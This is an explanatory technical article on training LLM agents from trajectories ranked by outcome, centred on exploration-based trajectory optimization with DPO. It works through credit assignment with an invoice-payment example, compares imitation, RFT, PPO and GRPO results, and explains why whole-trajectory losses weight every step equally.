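# Training LLM agents on trajectories ranked by outcome, and why this can miss the step that went wrong

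## Agents, trajectories and rewards that arrive at the end

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to an environment where the text it generates has effects, such as a web shop, a command line or a company's payment system. The agent works on a task over several steps and reads the result of each action before it produces the next. One common way to train agents is to let the model attempt the same task several times, rank the attempts by how they ended, and adjust the model so that the better attempts become more likely. This saves the work of judging each step. But it can miss the step that went wrong, because a failed attempt can consist mostly of good steps and a successful one can contain a bad step that happened to do no harm.

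### The agent loop

An agent might pay an invoice in six steps. It opens the invoice, reads the supplier's name and the amount, selects the supplier's account in the payment system, enters the amount and a reference, reviews the summary page, and submits the payment.

At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a click on one of the accounts in a list. Software around the model carries out the action, and the environment returns an observation, in this case the page with that account's details. The model then generates the next step from the instruction and all actions and observations so far. The loop stops when the agent issues a finishing action or reaches a step limit. A trajectory is the complete record of an attempt, with the instruction, actions and observations in order.

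Writing reasoning between actions goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a method for prompting language models. A thought does not change the environment or produce an observation, but it stays in the history and so influences later steps. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) treats a thought and the action that follows it as one unit. From here on, "action" means the two together.

The agent's history may omit parts of the environment's true state. For example, a payment system may contain records for two suppliers with nearly identical names while the page on screen shows only one. The usual formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which each action changes a hidden state and the agent must rely only on its observations.

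### The probability of a trajectory

In this role the model is a policy: a rule that gives every possible next action a probability, given the history. The usual symbol is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a whole trajectory is the product of the chances of its parts, each given what came before. Some parts come from the agent and the others from the environment:

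$$P(e\mid u)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(a_j\mid u,a_1,o_1,\ldots,o_{j-1})\;\times\;\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}P_{\text{env}}(o_j\mid u,a_1,o_1,\ldots,a_j)$$

Here $u$ is the instruction, $a_j$ the $j$-th action, $o_j$ the observation after it, and $e$ the trajectory with its $n$ actions. The second product does not contain $\theta$, because no change to the model alters how the payment system responds to a given click. Song and colleagues leave it out and define the probability of a trajectory under the policy as the first product alone. Its logarithm is a sum:

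$$\log\pi_\theta(e\mid u)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid u,a_1,o_1,\ldots,o_{j-1})$$

Each action contributes one term. Nothing in the formula gives the choice of account more weight than the click that opened the invoice.

A trajectory is one long string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The training program computes a log-probability for every token, then multiplies those of the instruction and the observations by zero, which is called masking. The probability of each action still depends on the observations, but the program does not train the model to generate them. Without masking, much of the training would go into predicting web pages and error messages.

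### Imitating an expert

The simplest way to train an agent is to collect trajectories from an expert and raise their probability, which means minimising the negative of the sum above. This is imitation learning, and this plain form of it is called behavioral cloning. The expert need not be human. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists people, stronger models, the agent's own exploration and teams of cooperating agents as sources of trajectories. Song and colleagues combined human demonstrations, GPT-4 runs that scored above 0.7 out of 1, and solutions from a search program. They then used GPT-4 to write the reasoning text that the original demonstrations lacked.

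In the same experiments, imitation raised the average score of a small open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 17.9 to 63.1 out of 100 on a shopping task and from 0 to 60 on household chores. Its main weakness is that the agent trains only on situations the expert reached. Once the agent makes a mistake of its own, its history is unlike any in its training data, and further mistakes become more likely.

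A short calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose the agent errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and suppose that after its first error every remaining step goes wrong too. In a task of $T$ steps, an error at the first step costs $T$ bad steps, an error at the second costs $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

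$$\varepsilon\,(T+(T-1)+\cdots+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With an error rate of 1%, the bound is about 0.5 bad steps for a ten-step task and about 50 for a hundred-step task. The general bound, $O(\varepsilon T^2)$, comes from Ross and colleagues (2011), and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies it to web agents. The bound describes the worst case, as Li, Qiang and colleagues point out in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026). An agent that can recover from its errors does better.

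Real agents do drift in this way. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared a student model with its expert on software repairs and found that their trajectories moved further apart as a run went on. In one run the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug. Given the same history, the expert found the bug, wrote a patch and tested it. On a benchmark of real software issues, training on the expert's part of such mixed runs improved on plain imitation by a relative 14% for a smaller model and 13% for a larger one. So drift measurably hurts performance, though in this setting by far less than in the worst case.

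Expert data also contain no failures, so an agent trained only to imitate experts gets no examples of the consequences of its own typical mistakes. To learn from its own attempts, an agent needs a way to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

### The outcome reward

That signal is usually an outcome reward, a single score given at the end of a trajectory for how the task turned out. It may be pass or fail (1 or 0) or a grade between 0 and 1. Research on training from such rewards often uses the same three simulated environments, all text-based. Song and colleagues used all three to test ETO, a method that builds training pairs from an agent's own failures, and measured the average length of the expert trajectories.

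| Environment | Task | Average expert length | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a written request | 4.9 steps | Graded, 0 to 1 |
| ScienceWorld | Carry out an elementary science experiment | 14.4 steps | Graded, 0 to 1 |
| ALFWorld | Complete a household chore | 10.1 steps | Pass or fail |

In WebShop the agent searches a catalogue of 1.18 million real products, and the episode ends when it clicks "buy". The formula for the reward appears in full in *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025):

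$$r=\frac{|U_{\text{att}}\cap Y_{\text{att}}|+|U_{\text{opt}}\cap Y_{\text{opt}}|+\mathbb{1}[y_{\text{price}}\le u_{\text{price}}]}{|U_{\text{att}}|+|U_{\text{opt}}|+1}\cdot r_{\text{type}}$$

$U$ is what the customer asked for and $Y$ is what the agent bought. The numerator counts the matching attributes and options (such as colour or size) and adds one point if the price is within the limit. A request with two attributes, one option and a price limit has four conditions, so a purchase that meets three of them earns 0.75. According to *WebShop* (2022), the last factor lowers the score when the purchase is obviously a different type of product, however well its attributes match.

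ScienceWorld gives partial credit for subgoals. Song and colleagues left out two types of task whose solutions were too long, which lowers its average to 14.4 steps and makes it somewhat easier for the agent. ALFWorld gives no partial credit, so an agent that finds the right object and puts it in the wrong place scores the same as one that never leaves the first room.

A graded reward carries more information than a pass or fail, but it is only a single number about the end result. In the ETO experiments, one agent had to buy a hair growth treatment in the option "3pc". It searched, opened a suitable product and bought it without selecting the option, earning a reward of 0.5. Another agent selected the option before buying and earned 1.0. A reader can quickly find the missing step in a run of three actions, but the score doesn't show where the mistake was, and a longer run has many more steps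 to check.

### Tasks of tens to hundreds of steps

Agents now work on much longer tasks than these. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 trajectories, which averaged 28 steps for repairs to software repositories, 33 for command-line tasks and 10 for biological data analysis. Some runs were as long as 200 steps. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), successful runs of office work with spreadsheets, calendars and browsers typically took 30 to 40 turns. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded an average of 239 turns and 89 minutes per run on 46 harder tasks, which include reproducing published experiments.

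The longest tasks are whole projects. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between two and ten hours for jobs such as writing a C compiler, and an average attempt used 27.2 million tokens. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks to produce a finished manuscript.

Step counts like these are rough. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, told agents in advance how many turns they had. Of the automatically generated command-line tasks that a model could solve, 94% then needed no more than three turns, because the model packed many commands into each turn. A high count can also result from failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the horizon a task requires from the one a run realizes, and note that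 repeated failures can stretch twenty operations into eighty. In one case, an agent took 98 actions and spent the last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply to a message it had sent to the wrong person. Training depends on the realized length, because every step the agent takes adds a term to the sum of log-probabilities, whether or not the task required it.

Partial credit becomes more useful at these lengths. In the experiments on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 50 of 782 runs reached at least 95% of the full score and 241 made almost no progress. The other 491 got part of the way, and a pass-or-fail reward would have given them all zero. The partial scores still come from a check of the machine's final state, so they show which parts of the job are missing but not which of the 200 or so steps went wrong.

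### Value, advantage and the invoice

Deciding how much each step contributed to the outcome is the problem of credit assignment. Two quantities make it precise, here in the notation of Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for the problem. The value of a point in a trajectory is the expected outcome reward $R$ if the current policy continues from there:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s]$$

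The symbol $s$ stands for the situation at that point, in practice usually the history so far. The advantage of an action is the amount by which it raises or lowers this expectation:

$$A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[R\mid s,a]-V(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action is better than what the policy does on average in that situation.

Suppose that in the invoice example the agent earns a reward of 1 if the right supplier receives the money and 0 otherwise. Steps 1 and 2, opening and reading the invoice, always go well, and the chance of success after them is 0.6. At step 3, the agent picks the right account with probability 5/6, which raises the chance of success to 0.7. The task can still fail after that, for instance if the agent leaves out the reference and the system rejects the payment. With probability 1/6 the agent picks the wrong account, and the chance of success drops to 0.1. Success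 is still possible because the agent sometimes notices the mistake on the summary page and goes back.

These figures agree with one another, since the value before step 3 has to equal the average over the two choices:

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 0.7+\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.1=\tfrac{3.5+0.1}{6}=0.6$$

The right account has an advantage of $0.7-0.6=+0.1$ and the wrong one an advantage of $0.1-0.6=-0.5$. The wrong account's advantage is five times as large in magnitude, but the policy chooses that account one-fifth as often, so the advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices. This holds for any policy at any point, because advantage measures each action against the policy's average.

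In 120 attempts that match these probabilities exactly, the outcomes look like this:

| | Right account at step 3 | Wrong account at step 3 | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier paid | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| Supplier not paid | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The agent fails in 48 of 120 attempts, or 40%. In only 18 of those failures does it choose the wrong account at step 3. In the other 30, it chooses correctly and the payment fails for a later reason. The reward is 0 in all 48 cases, so someone who saw only the rewards and blamed step 3 for every failure would be wrong about 30 of them.

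## Building preference pairs by letting the agent explore

A failed attempt to pay an invoice can be ranked below a successful one even if it earns a reward of 0. Exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains agents on such rankings. The agent first imitates experts, then attempts the same tasks itself and learns from pairs that compare its attempts with the experts' trajectories.

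### One round of exploration and training

ETO needs a set of training tasks with an expert trajectory for each. In the original experiments there were 1,938 such tasks in WebShop, 1,483 in ScienceWorld and 3,321 in ALFWorld. The procedure has five parts:

1. The model imitates the expert trajectories for three passes through the data. This produces the base agent.
2. The base agent attempts every training task once, and the environment scores each attempt.
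3. A program compares each score with the score of the expert's trajectory for the same task. If the scores differ, the two trajectories become a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one as the preferred side. If they are equal, the program discards both.
4. The agent trains on the pairs for three passes with direct preference optimization (DPO). This loss raises the probability of the preferred trajectory relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the agent from the start of the round.
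5. The newly trained agent replaces the base agent, and the next round starts again from the second part.

The expert trajectory is usually the preferred one. But some of the WebShop expert trajectories are GPT-4 runs with rewards only a little above 0.7, so if the agent earns 1.0 on the same task, its trajectory is preferred instead. A rejected trajectory can also be partly successful. For example, buying the hair growth treatment without its "3pc" option earns 0.5, and that trajectory is rejected if the expert's purchase earns 1.0.

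The frozen copy keeps the agent from changing too much in one round. A setting called $\beta$ controls how strict this limit is. Song and colleagues used 0.1 for WebShop and ScienceWorld and a stricter 0.5 for ALFWorld. The comparison covers whole trajectories, as if the agent's mistakes began with its first action.

### Imitation, successes only, and online learning

Plain imitation uses only the expert trajectory in each pair. ETO also uses the agent's own attempts, which contain typical mistakes that the expert data lack.

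Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) also lets the agent explore, but it adds only the successful attempts to the expert trajectories, then trains the agent to imitate the combined set. Suppose the 120 invoice attempts were single attempts at 120 different invoices, each with a successful expert trajectory. RFT would add the 72 successes to its training data and ignore the 48 failures. ETO would drop the 72 successes because they tie with the expert trajectories, and would pair each of the 48 failures, as the rejected trajectory, with the expert trajectory for the same invoice.

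In online reinforcement learning, the agent keeps making new attempts throughout training, and each update uses the rewards of recent ones. Song and colleagues compared ETO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common online method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Du and colleagues class DPO as reinforcement learning too, because it also aims to increase reward. But ETO collects all its attempts before training on them, so it needs the environment only between training phases. Song and colleagues chose this design because they considered online learning unstable and inefficient for LLM agents.

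### Results with Llama-2

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is now an old and weak model. The table gives the average reward on test tasks, multiplied by 100.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
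| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO's largest gain over imitation, 12 points, was on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, which differ from the training tasks in an important way. For example, an agent trained on boiling water might have to boil lead.

The test sets were small. On the 140 seen ALFWorld tasks, scores of 60.0 and 68.6 correspond to 84 and 96 successes. On WebShop's 200 test tasks, the ETO agent made 75 fully correct purchases and the imitation agent made 66. Song and colleagues give one score per method and don't report how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so RFT's half-point lead over imitation on WebShop is weak evidence that RFT is better. ETO's advantage is more credible because it recurred with other models. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, ETO raised Llama-2-13B from 57.6 to 68.6 and Mistral-7B from 52.2 to 62.5.

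In one ScienceWorld test task, for example, the agent had to find an animal. The imitation-trained agent looked around the living room twice and then chose a finger painting, right after writing that the painting was not the target. The ETO agent went outside, chose a frog egg and completed the task.

RFT may have gained so little because the imitation agent's attempts were too similar. When Song and colleagues had the agent try each WebShop task ten times and counted only the best attempt, the average reward rose only from 63.1 to 63.8. If ten attempts rarely include one that is better than usual, RFT has few new solutions to imitate. ETO can still learn from such attempts as long as the expert did better.

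PPO did slightly better than imitation learning on WebShop but far worse on ALFWorld. Song and colleagues blame the instability of online learning, which they expect to be worse when the reward is only pass or fail.

### Why the gains stopped after one or two rounds

ETO improved the agent for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but further rounds made it worse. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped. After the second and third, the agent scored below the imitation agent it started from. The table shows results for the number of rounds that worked best in each environment, which may slightly overstate how well ETO works.

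Song and colleagues explain the decline by overfitting. The agent explores the same training tasks in every round, and the expert trajectories never change. With a pass-or-fail reward and experts who always succeed, the expected number of pairs in a round is

$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of training tasks and $p_i$ the current agent's chance of solving task $i$. An agent that fails 40% of ALFWorld's 3,321 training tasks produces about 1,330 pairs. If training halves the failure rate, the next round produces about 660. The real numbers probably start lower, since the agent has already imitated the solutions to these very tasks.

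The remaining pairs are also less useful. They come mostly from tasks the agent keeps failing, and the preferred trajectory for each task is always the same expert one. If the agent fails a task in both of the first two rounds, it will have trained on that expert trajectory nine times by the end of the second round, three times during imitation and three times in each round. It can then reduce the loss by memorising the expert's wording, which doesn't help with new tasks.

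ETO may add to the problem by replacing the frozen copy at the start of every round. As a result, $\beta$ limits how far the agent moves within a round but not how far it drifts over several rounds.

Later work fits the explanation that the data run out. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, paired single expert actions with the agent's likely mistakes. They collected new mistakes in every round but kept the expert data fixed. Their 2-billion-parameter model improved for several rounds and then began to overfit, while their 9-billion-parameter model reached its best score after one round and then mostly levelled off. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent whose training system generates new tasks for each version of the model, matched to what that version can do. Its solve rate rose in all five rounds, by 11.7, 3.4, 5.6, 3.0 and 5.4 percentage points, which shows that repeated rounds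 need not end in decline. However, FrogNano was trained by reinforcement learning, not on preference pairs, so comparing it with ETO does not isolate the effect of new tasks.

### Exploring without experts

Expert trajectories are expensive, so Song and colleagues also tried ETO on WebShop without them. They skipped imitation, let the untrained Llama-2-7B-Chat attempt each task with more random sampling, and paired its own attempts by reward.

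| Training without experts | Average reward on WebShop |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO alone | 12.5 |
| RFT alone | 48.4 |
| RFT, then ETO | 51.2 |

ETO alone made the agent worse, probably because the better of two poor attempts is often still poor. If one attempt earns 0.1 and the other 0.3, DPO favours the second, although neither is a good example of how to shop. RFT trains the agent only on its own successes, so a weak model learns from its few good attempts. Once RFT had produced a more capable agent, training it on preference pairs added another 2.8 points. The combination still scored well below the 63.1 achieved by imitating experts.

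Chen and Yuille saw an even worse failure when they skipped imitation training and trained directly on pairs of single actions. Accuracy on a tool-use benchmark fell to 0% for both models they tested because the models no longer produced actions in a format the software could read. Preference pairs seem to work best for correcting an agent that can already do much of the task.

### Online learning after 2024

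PPO's poor results in the ETO experiments are weak evidence of what online learning can do now. In *SAPO* (2026), a PPO baseline with the newer model Qwen2.5-7B completed 95.8% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.3% of WebShop tasks. The ETO agent, which used Llama-2-7B, completed 68.6% of seen ALFWorld tasks and 37.5% of WebShop tasks. The base models differ, so these figures do not measure one method's advantage over the other.

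PPO's results also depend heavily on how well someone sets it up. With the same small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, PPO solved 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) and 93.0% in *SAPO*. Song and colleagues' score of 22.1 is therefore better evidence about one early setup than about online learning in general.

Online methods need many more attempts. The training runs in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) consist of 250 updates, each with eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 32,000 attempts. ETO's single round on ALFWorld used 3,321 attempts.

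Chen and Yuille directly compared imitation, ETO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on current models, training three sizes of Qwen3.5 with each method. GRPO is an online method that scores each trajectory against the average of a group of trajectories for the same task. The success rates below are for the retail part of τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer over a long conversation. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three training runs.

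| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18.0% ± 2.0 | 20.4% ± 2.1 | 21.7% ± 2.2 |
| ETO | 28.5% ± 2.2 | 32.6% ± 1.9 | 20.9% ± 11.8 |
| GRPO | 32.1% ± 1.9 | 35.4% ± 1.8 | 40.0% ± 2.5 |

ETO clearly beat imitation at the two smaller sizes. At the largest size, its average fell slightly below imitation and its runs varied widely, which Chen and Yuille attribute to learning from full trajectories. Three runs are too few to tell how often such training goes badly. GRPO did better than ETO at every size here, but ETO had the higher average at every size on StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark where the attempts in a GRPO group often all succeeded or all failed, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from.

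This is the online version of the ties that ETO discards. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which trains computer-use agents with GRPO in generated environments, reports the same problem with small models. To address it, the paper uses a checklist to give partial credit and allows up to three times as many attempts per task. An online method can keep sampling until outcomes differ, but ETO makes only one attempt per task in each round.

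### Preference pairs in 2025 and 2026

Some developers still train on whole trajectories ranked by outcome, usually as a middle stage. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes an open research agent trained first to imitate experts, then with DPO, and finally with GRPO. Its successor, in the MiroMind Team's *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), keeps this order and adds an earlier stage that trains single planning and reasoning steps. These agents search the web and run code, and the tests allow up to 200 or 300 turns, so the tasks can be far longer than ETO's.

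MiroThinker builds its pairs from trajectories the agent produces after imitation training, and ranks them by whether the final answer is correct. It avoids rules about plan length or number of steps because the team found that they introduce biases. A preferred trajectory must contain coherent reasoning and an explicit plan. A rejected one must still reach a valid final answer, which excludes runs that broke off, so the agent learns more from wrong answers than from malformed ones. Unlike ETO's loss, MiroThinker's also includes an imitation term for the preferred trajectory.

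Other developers have kept DPO but compare single actions. *UI-TARS* (2025) describes an agent that operates computers and phones through their screens. Human annotators found a wrong action in the agent's attempts and supplied a better one, and DPO then trained the agent to prefer the correction. The annotators also refined or expanded the set of task instructions in each round.

*EvoCUA* (2026), on another computer-use agent, builds its preference pairs around the first point where a failed attempt departs from a successful one. It explicitly rejects pairs of whole trajectories for long tasks because, once two attempts have taken different paths, the agent sees different screens and its later actions no longer respond to the same situation. In the 32-billion-parameter version, RFT raised the success rate by 3.13 percentage points and DPO by a further 3.21. A second round of both added 1.90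 points, less than a third of the first round's gain.

*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) uses preference pairs to correct one specific behaviour in coding agents. The pairs come from turns where runs diverge. In one pair, the preferred action is to run the tests after a change, and the rejected action, from another run, is to submit the work.

Saving compute is a common reason to keep a preference stage before reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) describes models for professional research that were trained with DPO first because it takes much less compute than online learning, and because plain imitation quickly damaged their general abilities. For the agent's tasks, the developers took recorded research runs, stopped at a chosen decision and had several models continue from there. In one type of pair, the preferred response calls a search tool and the rejected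 one answers from memory, often with invented links.

Training on preference pairs could make an agent more reliable but narrow the range of solutions it tries, giving reinforcement learning fewer kinds of solutions to learn from. To check for this, the Thomson developers sampled several responses per task and compared the best reward among them before and after DPO. The best reward was higher after DPO for every number of samples they tried. The comparison covers both the general preference training and the agent-specific part, so it does not show how much the agent's pairs contributed.

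*Sequent-Prover* (2026) found a more modest effect in agents that write formal reasoning for a computer to check. It compared two 4-billion-parameter models, one trained with imitation and one with DPO. Both solved 7,213 of the problems at least once, while only the DPO model solved another 25 and only the imitation model solved another 8. DPO mainly made the model solve problems more consistently across repeated attempts.

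Preference pairs may still be a reasonable substitute for online learning. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards and no limit on the size of updates, a variant of GRPO learns from the same differences between successful and failed trajectories as DPO, but weights them differently. The paper uses DPO to avoid repeatedly sampling new attempts. However, the proof concerns the direction of an update on given data, and sampling new attempts also changes which mistakes the data contain.

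The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent trained online, in repeated cycles of imitation, RFT and PPO, instead of with its predecessor's final DPO stage. The report criticises correcting finished attempts as inefficient, because a weakness becomes visible only after the task has failed. Annotators instead watch the agent work and can override an action before it takes effect, so their corrections apply to situations the current agent reaches. The reinforcement learning that follows still relies mainly on the final outcome.

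## What a ranked pair teaches about each step

ETO's loss compares the two trajectories in each pair as wholes and does not score individual steps. Training still changes the probability of every action in both trajectories, because a trajectory's probability is the product of its actions' probabilities. The loss weights every action in a trajectory equally, so when an invoice payment fails because the agent chose the wrong account, opening the invoice correctly gets the same downward weight as choosing that account.

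### From a ranking to a loss

The derivation starts with a model of how rewards lead to preferences, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $e_w$ is the preferred trajectory for instruction $u$, $e_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the reward, then

$$p(e_w\succ e_l\mid u)=\sigma\big(r(u,e_w)-r(u,e_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives about 0.73.

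The other ingredient is the goal of training, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the frozen copy of the agent, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\pi}[r(u,e)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(e\mid u)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over trajectories sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets its price. The objective can be rearranged into

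$$\beta\log Z(u)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(e\mid u)=\frac{1}{Z(u)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)\,\exp\!\big(r(u,e)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(u)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities of all trajectories sum to 1. The first term does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of success (reward 1) over failure (reward 0) by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With the $\beta=0.5$ that Song and colleagues used for ALFWorld, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. An agent that starts with a 60% success rate would end at almost 100% in the first case and about 92% in the second.

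Nobody can compute $Z(u)$, since it sums over every possible trajectory. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO for single responses, gets around this by solving for the reward:

$$r(u,e)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(e\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)}+\beta\log Z(u)$$

Both trajectories in a pair belong to the same instruction, so $\log Z(u)$ disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The last move is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and make the observed rankings as probable as possible. Song and colleagues apply this to whole trajectories:

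$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w\mid u)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l\mid u)}\right)\right]$$

The environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratios, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's actions. The reward determines which trajectory is $e_w$ but doesn't appear in the loss, so it makes no difference to the loss whether a rejected purchase scored 0.5 or 0.

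### The same weight for every action

Let $h_j$ be the history before action $a_j$, and let $m$ be the expression inside $\sigma$, the margin by which training already favours the preferred trajectory. The logarithm of each trajectory's probability is a sum over its actions, so the gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{j}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_j^w\mid h_j^w)-\sum_{k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_k^l\mid h_k^l)\right]$$

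Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which pushes up the probability of every action in the preferred trajectory and pushes down that of every action in the rejected one. The factor in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, depends on the whole pair, so it is the same for every action.

At the start of training the policy equals its frozen copy, so $m=0$ and $\sigma(0)=0.5$. With $\beta=0.1$, every action's log-probability gets a weight of 0.05. Here are the first three steps of a failed payment, with the advantages from the invoice example:

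| Step in the failed attempt | Advantage | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the invoice | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2. Read the supplier's name and the amount | 0 | −0.05 |
| 3. Select the wrong account | −0.5 | −0.05 |

In 30 of the 48 failures, the agent selected the right account and the payment failed later. In these cases, the update lowers the probability of an action with an advantage of +0.1, again with weight 0.05. The weight shrinks as training continues, but equally for all steps. For example, the weight is about 0.012 once the margin reaches 2.

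Steps with equal weights can still change by different amounts. If a model chooses between options with a softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, a small increase in an option's score changes its log-probability in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is its current probability. Lowering the score of a choice the model makes 99% of the time therefore has little effect at first, which protects routine steps to some extent. But the loss applies to the exact text of the reasoning and the action. Even an agent that is certain to open the invoice can phrase its reason in many ways, so any one phrasing may have a low probability and less of this protection.

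Long steps also account for more of the total update, since each token contributes a term. Chen and Yuille, who compare single actions, divide $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's token count so that long actions do not dominate short ones.

### When shared steps cancel

Some correct steps are not pushed down. If both trajectories begin with exactly the same text, the terms for that text are identical but have opposite signs, so they cancel up to the first token that differs. After that the histories differ, so even the same click, described in the same words, has a different conditional probability in each trajectory.

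An expert's trajectory rarely shares much text with the agent's. Suppose the expert's first thought is "I need the invoice details before I can pay" and the agent's is "Let me open the invoice first". Almost nothing cancels, even though both then click on the same file. An agent trained to imitate the expert may reproduce some openings word for word, particularly on its training tasks, but one different word in step 1 ends exact cancellation for the remaining steps.

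Song and colleagues list this among ETO's limitations. Their comparison assumes that the agent acts wrongly "right from the beginning", but in practice it may go wrong later, for example at the third step. They would prefer to find that step and collect an expert's continuation from there, but most environments don't reveal where it is. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Watch Every Step!* that ETO treats a trajectory as a single entity and so leaves information about the process unused.

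*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the extra steps matter. Its agents negotiate and cooperate in simulated conversations, and GPT-4o grades how well they reach their goals from 0 to 10. GPT-4o also picked out a faulty turn in each poor conversation, and the agent produced a better conversation from that point. Imitation alone scored 7.81, and training on all the turns from the faulty one to the end scored 8.19. Using only three turns from each conversation scored 8.40, and letting GPT-4o choose the relevant stretch scored 8.56. Leaving out turns that had little to do with the result therefore helped, but the agent improved even when trained on them. Each score comes from a single test, and the full-length conversations also differed in length, which causes other problems.

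### Trajectories of unequal length

Failed attempts are often longer than expert ones, because a stuck agent repeats itself. If the expert needs 10 steps and the agent fails after 50, the loss pushes the probabilities of 10 actions up and 50 down. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) grouped failed ScienceWorld attempts by length, with the same number of pairs in each group. Many of these attempts contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The longer the failed attempts were, the worse the agent trained with DPO performed.

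Shi and colleagues' alternative, DMPO, accounts for the separate choice an agent makes after every observation. Treating a trajectory as a single choice gives one constant $Z(u)$ per instruction, but with separate choices the constant depends on the situation at each step and no longer cancels. DMPO therefore changes the penalty to compare how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there, rather than comparing the policies directly. This makes $Z$ the same in every situation, but $\log Z$ now appears once per step, so a 50-step trajectory contains more copies of it than a 10-step one. Dividing each trajectory's sum by its total weight leaves one copy on each side, and these cancel.

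The resulting loss looks like ETO's, except that it multiplies each action's term by

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

where $T$ is the trajectory's length, $t$ counts steps from zero, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the weights for a 10-step trajectory add up to about 4.6 and those for a 50-step one to about 9.7. The longer trajectory now has roughly twice the total weight of the shorter one instead of five times.

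However, the weights always fall from one step to the next. For the six steps of the invoice payment they are 1, 0.79, 0.59, 0.42, 0.27 and 0.13, so DMPO would push against opening the invoice more strongly than against choosing the wrong account. Shi and colleagues see the emphasis on early steps as an advantage because the late steps of a failed attempt are often noise, and smaller values of $\gamma$ did work better with noisy failures. The weights are a reasonable way to ignore an agent repeating itself, but they depend on a step's position, not on whether the step was wrong.

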